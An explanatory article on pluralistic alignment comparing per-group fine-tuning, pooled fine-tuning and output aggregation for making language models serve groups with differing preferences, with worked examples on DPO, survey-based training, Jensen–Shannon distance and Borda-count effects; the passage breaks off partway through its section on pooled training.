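# Fine-tuning versus combining model outputs: two ways to make language models serve groups with different preferences

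## What it means for a language model to serve a group's preferences

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Before releasing a model, developers train it further on human judgments so that its answers suit the people who will use it, a step known as alignment. They usually pool everyone's judgments and produce one model. This works when people agree on what makes a good answer. But when they disagree, as they do about immigration, religion, or whether a strong economy matters more than democracy, a model fitted to the average of their judgments may suit few of them.

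Pluralistic alignment is research on how to serve these differences instead of averaging them away. Much of this work follows one of two approaches. A developer can train a model on feedback from the people in question, or combine the outputs of several models, or of several differently instructed copies of one model, when a user asks something.

### Inside the model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the model's output distribution. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

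A model's output distribution is easy to measure on a multiple-choice question. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models survey questions, took the probability of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token, ignored every other token, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If a model gives 0.30 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and 0.60 to tokens that aren't answers, its answer distribution is 75% A and 25% B. Researchers can also sample many replies and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages. These methods can give different results, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating them as interchangeable in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

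The model computes the scores through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its parameters are the numbers used in that arithmetic, and even a small model has several billion of them. Training adjusts the parameters, and fine-tuning adjusts them further after the main training, using a smaller and more specific set of data. Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every parameter. A common technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so a developer can store one large model and a small add-on for each group.

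Wu and Bodhwani sort methods by whether information about preferences enters the system through the input, the parameters, or the outputs. Fine-tuning changes the parameters before anyone uses the system. Per-group fine-tuning trains a separate model, or a separate set of added parameters, on each group's feedback, while pooled fine-tuning trains one model on the feedback of several groups together. Output aggregation combines the models' output distributions without changing their parameters. Suppose a model tuned for nurses gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and a model tuned for hospital managers gives it 0.4. If each group has a weight of one half, the system answers "yes" with probability 0.6, the weighted sum of the two.

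The simplest intervention is to change only the input, for example by writing "answer as a nurse would" above the question. This is useful here mainly as an easy way to get the several distributions that aggregation needs.

### Groups and their feedback

A group here is any set of people whom a developer wants to serve together, such as a country, a party's voters or a profession. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for any collection of agents, including a single persona. Members of a group don't have to agree with each other. Groups can also overlap, since one person can be a nurse, a Catholic and over 65, and this complicates adding groups up into a population.

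Developers use two kinds of feedback to learn what a group wants. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a survey, a person picks one answer from a fixed list. To turn a survey into preference data, Zhao and colleagues treat each answer option as a possible response and score it by the share of the group that chose it.

Surveys record what people think, while comparisons record what they would like to read. A voter who wants much less immigration may still prefer a chatbot that sets out both sides, and an opinion poll would not reveal that. Comparisons are limited too, because people cannot choose a view that never appears among the candidate responses, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. If all the responses are bland, even a large and varied group of raters cannot show which other views they would have preferred.

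Preferences are also harder to measure in small groups. Splitting a national survey by age, then religion, then education makes the groups more specific but leaves fewer respondents in each, until the measured differences between groups are partly noise.

### Three goals

"Serving a group" is still vague. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) splits it into three goals that most later work has adopted.

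- *Overton pluralism*: the model's reply covers all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- *Steerable pluralism*: given a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a party or a moral theory, the model's reply faithfully reflects it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

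*Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a country should drastically reduce immigration. An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the reasonable positions. A steerable model argues against the cut when asked for a far-left view and for it when asked for a far-right view. If 80% of the population opposes the cut, a distributionally pluralistic model answers "No" 80% of the time and "Yes" 20%.

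All three goals have weaknesses. The Overton goal depends on who decides what is reasonable, and a badly drawn window presents fringe claims as if they were on par with sound ones. Definitions of "reasonable" also differ. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Shetty and colleagues write that a majority would have to agree, which taken literally would exclude the 20% in their own example. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives are acceptable, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. Matching a distribution requires a target population, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously have, and it reproduces common opinions even when they are harmful.

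A method can do well on one goal and badly on another. The model that answers "No" 80% of the time matches the population perfectly, but four users in five never see the minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give a subtler case, in which a group's answers split 70%, 20% and 10% and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only a tenth of the probability, but it leaves out the opinion of one person in ten. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to meet all three goals at once.

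Steering can also change a model's answers greatly but produce a caricature of the group. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russian respondents had called it morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default, and 73.9% when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond. With that prompt, it gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians had chosen.

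A model can likewise match a whole population's preferences while failing the groups within it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size favour an option at 80% and 20%, and a model reverses the two figures. The overall figure is 50% in both cases, so the model matches the population perfectly. Readers therefore need to know which goal and whose preferences are meant before they can check a claim that a method serves people's preferences.

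The two approaches suit different goals, though each can be used for either. Per-group fine-tuning suits steering, because the developer can give each user the model tuned for that user's group. A weighted sum of distributions suits population matching, because when groups don't overlap and together make up the population, the population's answer shares are the weighted sum of the groups' shares.

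### From comparisons to a trained model

Fine-tuning on comparisons needs a bridge from "people picked this one" to a number that training can push up. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a reward r, a number for how much a person or group likes it, and that

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 means the better response wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. These win rates depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change them. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

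They then train the language model to earn high reward without wandering too far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model, written π_ref. For a prompt x and responses y, the standard objective is to find the model π that maximises

(average reward of π's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents the model from giving only a single high-scoring response.

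This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason is short. With some rearranging, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model produces answers A and B equally often, and the group's reward for A is higher by 1. The tuned model then produces A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. If the reference model had produced A only 20% of the time, tuning with β = 1 would raise that to just 40%, because the tuned model keeps some of the reference model's leaning toward B.

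In the example, the group picks A over B 73% of the time, but a model tuned with a small β picks A almost always. This is a success if the goal is to give each user the reply that the group likes best. If the goal is to reproduce the group's spread of opinion, the model fails even though the training worked correctly, because the training objective is to get high reward, not to match the group's shares.

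Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the solution to express the reward as β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets a developer train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

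All of this assumes that a single reward function describes everyone who supplied the comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it generally can't, because a mixture of individuals with different rewards need not follow any Bradley–Terry model, even if each individual does. The assumption is a tolerable simplification for one fairly like-minded group, but it is false for several groups pooled together. DPO then ranks responses by something close to a vote count (the Borda count) rather than by average reward.

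### Measuring the fit

Most experiments that compare methods for serving groups use survey questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA or both. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answers broken down by 60 US demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with answers broken down by country. Later papers often use only part of a collection, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, used 500 questions and 22 groups from OpinionQA.

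To compare a model's answers with a country's, Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance. For distributions P and Q, let M be the midpoint (P + Q) / 2. Then

distance(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M) ).

One of their questions is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If we treat the question as having only two answers, the model's distribution is (0.0135, 0.9865) and the American one is (0.412, 0.588). The midpoint is (0.2128, 0.7873). With natural logarithms, the divergence from the midpoint is 0.185 for the model and 0.101 for the Americans. These average 0.143, and the distance is the square root of that average, 0.378.

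On this scale, identical distributions score 0 and distributions with nothing in common score 0.833. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1, and the earlier pair of distributions would score 0.454. Some papers report the divergence, which is the square of the distance. A "JSD of 0.14" could therefore mean several things, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both the quantity and the base.

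In Russia, 83.08% chose the strong economy. That puts Russians 0.646 from the model and 0.312 from Americans, so on this question the model is further from Americans than Russians are. One fixed set of answers can't serve both countries, because Jensen–Shannon distances obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Any single distribution must therefore lie at least 0.156, half the distance between the two countries, from one of them. Training can't change that, so either the model has to answer differently for different groups or someone has to choose a compromise.

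The measure ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey says "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores as badly as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues avoided this by using the Wasserstein distance, which increases the further probability has to move along the scale. The choice of measure may not matter much. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 59.3% of GlobalOpinionQA's questions as having ordered answers, rescored their experiments with a Wasserstein-type measure, and reached the same conclusions.

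Sorensen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how ordinary alignment changes a model's spread of opinion. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from US answers was 0.43 before alignment and 0.56 after. For Gemma 7B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also increased in every other comparison they ran, except for GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These models are old, and alignment changed more about them than a single penalised objective can explain, but the direction of the change is what we would expect from the arithmetic with a small β.

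A good score on such a survey is evidence about distributional pluralism and little else. Santurkar and colleagues presented OpinionQA as a probe and said that developers should not optimise for it indiscriminately.

### The two approaches often come together

Fine-tuning and combining outputs can be used together, because a developer decides separately how to obtain a distribution for each group and whether to combine the distributions afterwards. Many aggregation systems begin with fine-tuning. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), for example, describes a system that fine-tunes a small model for each of several communities before doing any averaging. Demographic Pluralism, the method of Wu, Chen and colleagues, also averages but involves no fine-tuning. It prompts existing models with invented people of various ages, religions and levels of education, collects an answer distribution for each viewpoint,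 and takes the mean.

This makes some published comparisons easy to misread. Wu and colleagues report that their method comes closer to national survey answers than Modular Pluralism does, but both methods combine model outputs. The result is evidence about whether it is better to combine prompted viewpoints or fine-tuned community models, but it provides very little evidence about whether to combine outputs at all.

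## Fine-tuning a separate model for each group

To build a model for nurses, a developer first collects survey answers, ratings of responses, or pairwise comparisons from nurses alone. The developer then picks a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the feedback, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce it. After training, the developer puts the nurses' model on a server alongside the models for other groups. Software sends each user to one of these models, for example based on a profile the user has filled in.

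### Storing one model per group

A language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers h, by matrices such as W₀. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in every matrix, so ten groups need ten complete models. Low-rank adaptation leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

output = W₀h + BAh.

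Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A compresses the input to 8 numbers, and B expands them back to 4,096. Together, A and B have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many as W₀.

A developer who adds such a pair to two matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers trains about 4.2 million numbers. They take up roughly 8 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model, and a server can switch adapters from one user to the next. But an adapter is less flexible than full fine-tuning, because each correction depends on only 8 numbers computed from the input.

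### Training on survey answers

Survey data offer a simple loss. The developer reads the model's answer distribution off its next-token probabilities for the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did. If p_i is the share of the group that chose option i, and q_i is the model's probability for it, the loss is the KL divergence

loss = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i).

This is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares. It is large when the model gives very little probability to an answer that many people chose, so training pushes the model to cover every common answer.

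The World Values Survey asked people in Andorra how interested they were in politics, and 15.16% said "very", 29.02% "somewhat", 28.31% "not very" and 27.51% "not at all". Suppose an untuned model assigns these answers probabilities of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the four terms of the loss are 0.0631, −0.2108, 0.0984 and 0.2784, which add up to 0.229.

The direction of each training update comes from the slope of the loss with respect to each option's score, which is q_i − p_i, the model's probability minus the group's share. The slope is +0.31 for "somewhat", so its score should fall, and −0.175 for "not at all", so its score should rise. Subtracting each slope from its score once changes the probabilities to 11.9%, 49.9%, 24.6% and 13.5%, and halves the loss to 0.114. Real training changes the scores only indirectly, through parameters that also produce the answers to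 every other question, so it takes many much smaller steps and never fits everything perfectly.

This loss suits distributional pluralism better than reward-based training with a small β, which would put nearly all the probability on "somewhat", an answer only 29% of Andorrans chose.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this loss to the World Values Survey. Their prompts asked how someone from a named country would answer. They trained rank-8 adapters for seven models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 150 questions and 46 countries. They then tested the models on countries and a block of political questions that were not in the training data.

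The table gives Cao and colleagues' results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1. For the middle column, they kept the tuned model but replaced the country in the prompt with a random one.

| Test set | Prompting only | Tuned, random country named | Tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
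| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Tuning helped on every test set. Tuned models handled new countries fairly well when the questions were familiar, but their results were about 0.1 worse on new questions, even for countries in the training data. This is a problem for using such a model in place of a survey, since the questions worth asking are mostly new ones.

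Tuning raised the average score by 0.210, and 0.173 of that gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country (middle column). So more than four fifths of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer surveys, and the rest came from learning how countries differ. People in different countries answer many questions alike, so a random country is often a decent substitute for the right one. This similarity also limits how much a group-specific model could gain on those questions.

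The gain from tuning also depends on the starting model. The base version of Llama 3 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0.765 before tuning and 0.812 after. On new questions it gained only 0.011 to 0.021. The Instruct version started much lower and ended with nearly the same score, so a good part of its improvement seems to come from restoring the range of opinion that ordinary alignment had narrowed.

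Cao and colleagues also shuffled the answer options, which lowered the tuned model's score on the African countries with training questions from 0.881 to 0.820. This drop is slightly larger than the one from naming the wrong country. As they note, it is small compared with the total gain from tuning, but it is not small compared with the part of that gain that concerns the country.

The results carried over to a different survey. On Pew's Global Attitudes questions for ten countries, the tuned Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.767, against 0.617 for prompting. Its most likely answer matched the country's most popular answer 56% of the time, up from 47%. But every model's predictions varied less between countries than people's real answers, and Cao and colleagues advise against using language models to simulate survey results for now.

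### Groups within one country

Groups within a country may be harder to tell apart than countries. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same method to 22 US groups, such as Southerners, Republicans, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and leaves out the surveys that OpinionQA draws on. They tested on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

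Suh and colleagues measured fit with the Wasserstein distance, where lower is better. On OpinionQA, a model that gives every option the same probability scores 0.178. Llama 2 7B did only slightly better, at 0.173, when the prompt described the group, but scored 0.106 after fine-tuning. Even a perfect method could not be expected to score zero, because a survey reaches only a sample of each group. By resampling the respondents, they estimated the lowest score to expect at 0.031.

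They report that tuning cut the distance by 32–46% compared with the best alternative for each model, but the distances they list for their four models give cuts of 32–40%. On the General Social Survey they report a cut of 39–42%, so the models had learned more than the habits of one polling organisation.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B closed an average of 47% of the gap between prompting and the sampling floor, with a range of 38% to 54% across the 22 groups. Suh and colleagues gave each group the same number of training examples, which they think explains why the gains were so even. The model also improved on groups missing from its training data. Tuning closed about 45% of the gap for age groups, although the data contained no breakdown by age.

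Suh and colleagues used education to test whether this gain reflects learning about specific groups or, again, just a better idea of how Americans answer polls. Among real respondents, opinions differ more as the gap in schooling widens. The tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although it had trained on only two of them, and the untuned model didn't. This is better evidence of sensitivity to the group than Cao and colleagues' country swap, though it doesn't show how much of the total gain comes from that sensitivity.

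Results also depend on what the model is trained to predict. Some earlier methods trained only on each group's most popular answer, while others repeated each question many times, with answers in proportion to their popularity. Suh and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 2 7B and found that training on only the most popular answer did worst. Repeating questions did much better, but training directly on the share of the group that chose each answer did better still and needed far fewer examples.

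More data kept helping, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72–78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to improve from 0.096 to 0.07. If that data had to come from new questions, it would take about 80,000 of them. SubPOP's training questions came from 53 Pew surveys, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so collecting that many questions would take more than sixty years.

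### One shared adapter or many separate ones

Both experiments trained one set of added parameters on everyone's answers and named the group in the prompt. They therefore tested pooled fine-tuning with group labels, not a separate model for each group. They are still the best evidence on how well training on group shares works, but the difference matters.

A shared adapter can use one group's answers to predict another's. If Kenyans and Nigerians answer a hundred questions alike, training on Kenyan data improves the predictions for Nigeria. A shared adapter can also predict answers for a group that isn't in its training data, provided the prompt describes that group in words the base model has already learned. A separate adapter for Nigeria learns only from Nigerian data, and a country that nobody has surveyed has no adapter.

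In return, a developer can add, correct or delete the Nigerian adapter without changing the Kenyan one. Separate adapters also don't need a description of the group that the model understands, because each is trained only on that group's answers. A shared model has to connect the word "Hindu" in a prompt with the answers that American Hindus gave, and it may rely on whatever stereotype it already had.

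In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system between the two, with eight adapters inside one model. At each layer, a small component called a router takes in the text and the user's demographic profile, scores every adapter, and activates the two with the highest scores. It then adds their corrections together, weighted by their scores. The router learns which adapters to use during training, without anyone assigning them to countries. In a plot of which adapters it activated for 65 countries, culturally similar countries were close together.

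Sun and colleagues compared CuMA with one shared adapter and with full fine-tuning, using Qwen3 8B to predict people's answers to World Values Survey questions from their demographic profiles. CuMA was correct 50.6% of the time, full fine-tuning 45.5%, and the shared adapter 40.1%. When they hid the profile from the router, CuMA's accuracy fell to 47.1%, so about 3.5 points of its 5.1-point lead over full fine-tuning came from choosing adapters by demographic profile.

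CuMA also did better on profiles left out of training, where it still reached 48.1% while the shared adapter dropped to 32.4%, about the same as the untuned model. This seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' success on unseen age groups with a shared adapter. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues scored predictions of single answers from detailed profiles, while Suh and colleagues scored predictions of the share of each broad group that gave each answer.

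CuMA can generate text as well as answer surveys. After CuMA was further trained on preferences, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated its responses above a baseline model's in about 75–78% of comparisons on two collections of real user preferences. Full fine-tuning achieved about 64–69%. These results favour keeping some parameters separate, but they don't establish how far to take this, because Sun and colleagues did not test the extreme case of one adapter for each country.

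### Training on a group's ratings

Survey training produces a model that predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. Cao and colleagues say that their model is useful only for this task, and that they don't know whether the same training would improve a general-purpose chatbot. A developer who wants to change how a chatbot talks to people needs feedback on its replies.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected such feedback from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each one on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety training. To get a range of views, the researchers told it to answer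 as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person, or someone promoting equality, and sometimes gave it no instruction.

The groups rated the same replies differently, though the differences were modest. Ali and colleagues write that men found the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are easy to misread because they come from odds ratios (0.82 and 1.44). If half of the women agree that a reply is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 means that about 45% of otherwise similar men agree. If half of the White raters find a reply emotionally aware, about 59% of similar Black raters do. Conservatives also gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals, with an odds ratio of 1.27, so if half of the liberals find a reply emotionally aware, about 56% of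 similar conservatives do.

The researchers then used DPO and low-rank adapters to train a separate model on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White raters with Black raters. They used the same number of ratings for both groups in each comparison and repeated the training on seven small models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. The share of replies that counted as emotionally aware was 4.9 percentage points higher after training on ratings from liberals than on ratings from conservatives, and 4.6 points higher with ratings from White people than with ratings from Black people. Training on ratings of either toxicity or emotional awareness had no clear effect on the other.

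The last two results are surprising because conservative and Black raters had given the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One likely reason is that DPO uses only which reply a rater marked higher, so rating every reply generously has no effect on training. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, applied one definition of emotional awareness to every model. If Black raters define it differently, a model that fits their preferences perfectly could still score badly.

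So the experiment shows that whose feedback a developer uses changes the model, but not that the groups are better served, because Ali and colleagues did not ask members of each group whether they preferred their own group's model. Two human experts checked the judge on 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time, but this is only evidence that the scores follow the judge's definition.

Technical choices had larger effects than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues pooled all the toxicity ratings and varied how they prepared them. The numbers below are changes in toxicity compared with the untuned models.

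| What the model trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every individual rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every individual rating, agree or disagree only | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

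Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote. Some of this may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating leaves more and requiring full agreement leaves very little. But averaging came close to the best result even though it produces one label per reply, as a majority vote does. Keeping the information about how strongly people objected therefore seems to help. The comparison of scales also suggests this, although the researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers on the five-point one and did not ask people again.

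Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which "group" refers to a batch of replies to one prompt. GRPO samples several replies, gives each a reward, and makes those above the batch's average more likely. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and increased emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and increased emotional awareness by 0.029. Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced it by about 0.24, more than training for both qualities at once.

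A developer comparing a women's model with a men's model therefore has to keep all these settings the same. Switching from individual ratings to a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between the two groups' models.

### Groups with only a few examples

That study had little training data for either Black or White raters. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness in total. Many groups a developer might want to serve will provide far less data.

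In 2023, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each group on just 15 or 20 examples of that group's preferences. This did better than describing the group in a prompt, but not by enough to satisfy them. Training a reward model on the same data did worse, and they suspect that it memorised the examples.

Group Preference Optimization adds a second, smaller network and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The language model turns each question and candidate answer into a list of numbers. The small network receives several of these lists, together with the scores a group gave those answers, and predicts the group's scores for other answers.

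The network learns to do this from many groups. At each training step, the researchers pick a group, reveal a random part of its answers, and adjust the network to predict the rest. The network learns how a group's views on different questions are related, so it can make predictions for a new group from a handful of that group's answers without further training.

This method beat the strongest alternative by 7.1% on US groups absent from training and by 8.4% on countries, according to Zhao and colleagues' measure of fit. That alternative was usually a language model they had fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt, and it took about 4.7 times as long to train. For Nigeria, fewer than ten examples were enough for an improvement.

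Group Preference Optimization is, strictly speaking, an alternative to per-group fine-tuning. Its small network only predicts what a group would like, so a developer needs a way to use the predictions to shape the language model's replies. The developer could have the model write several replies and show the one with the highest predicted score, or use the scores as rewards for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tested only the predictions, on multiple-choice questions.

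Later methods need even less from a new group. Suh and colleagues' tuned model needs only a description of the group, without examples, and CuMA needs only a demographic profile. This works when the description is informative and the group resembles others in the training data. When a group's preferences differ from what its description suggests, as with a parish whose members vote differently from most of their church, a few real answers are probably more useful, and Group Preference Optimization can use them.

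### How finely to divide people

Storage barely limits how many groups a developer can serve. Sorting people by five traits with four values each would create 1,024 groups, and their 8-megabyte adapters would together take up less space than one copy of Llama 2 7B.

Data run out much sooner. A poll of 2,500 people would have between two and three respondents in each of those groups on average. Even single traits can be rare. Atheists made up 0.6% of one of the Pew surveys that Suh and colleagues used, which would be 15 people in a poll of 2,500. If one of them changes an answer, the group's share for that answer moves by almost 7 percentage points, and the model is trained to match that noisy share as if it were exact. Suh and colleagues estimated a sampling floor of 0.043 for people who had not finished high school, against 0.017 for high school graduates.

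The computing needed for training also grows with the number of groups. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on about 1,500 people and 15 topics, but they compared it with separate fine-tuning for each person on only one topic because the rest would have taken too much computing. A company has more computers than a university laboratory, but it also replaces its base model regularly, and it must then retrain every group's adapter because an adapter fits only the model it was trained on.

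Larger groups avoid these problems but contain more disagreement. A model that has learned the exact distribution of Andorrans' answers about their interest in politics would match a randomly chosen Andorran 26% of the time if it draws its answer from that distribution, and 29% of the time if it always gives the most popular answer. Guessing at random among the four options would match 25% of the time. However good the training is, knowing that someone is Andorran hardly helps predict their answer to this question.

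Ratings also vary within groups. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters within each group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups they checked. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from raters who disagree with one another about as much as men do.

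Finally, the system has to send each user to the right model. Sun and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their system, since profiles may be incomplete, wrong, or unavailable for privacy reasons. Even with a complete profile, training adapters for nurses, Catholics and people over 65 does not determine which one should answer someone who belongs to all three groups, or how to combine the adapters.

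## Fine-tuning one model on several groups' feedback

A developer who trains one model for everyone doesn't have to sort users into groups and can use all the feedback at once. If every training example is labeled with the group it came from, the model can still learn different answers for different groups, as the shared survey adapters did. But preference data usually leave out the group and record only that somebody preferred one reply to another, so training has to combine the choices of people who disagree into a single ranking of replies.

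*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students apply to US colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This is slightly better for most students and much worse for the ones who need the money.

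### Counting wins instead of averaging rewards

Replies about the grant have a higher average reward across students because a few students need them badly. Preference training still ranks them lower because it orders replies by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a reply wins when a randomly chosen person compares it with a reply drawn at random from the dataset. Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

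Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO. Training gives each response y a fitted reward r̂(y), which in DPO is β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The loss is at its lowest when, for every response,

average over rivals y′ of sigmoid(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Borda count of y.

The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict, and the right side is the win rate in the data. Since the left side rises with r̂(y), a response that wins more often must have a higher fitted reward. The ranking by win rate matches the ranking by reward when everyone shares the same rewards, but it may not when people's rewards differ.

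Shirali and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size and three summary lengths. Group A loves long summaries, group B loves short ones, and group C slightly prefers medium ones.

| Summary | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Group C's reward | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

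DPO ranks medium summaries first because they have the highest Borda count, even though they have the lowest average reward. Between medium and long, groups B and C each choose medium 73% of the time, because their reward gap is 1. Group A has a gap of 3 in favor of long and chooses long 95% of the time. No group can choose a response more than 100% of the time, so the extra strength of group A's preference hardly affects the Borda count.

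If the reference model writes all three lengths equally often and β is 0.1, DPO produces medium summaries only slightly more often than the others, 36% of the time versus 32% for each. A model trained on the average reward would write short and long summaries 49% of the time each, and medium ones less than 2%. So DPO's main failing in this example is that it barely distinguishes between the three lengths, even though two of the groups care a great deal about length.

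In another example, nine people in ten slightly prefer one reply, by a reward gap of 0.5. The tenth finds that reply offensive and prefers the alternative by 10.5. The majority's choice wins 56% of comparisons, even though its average reward is lower.

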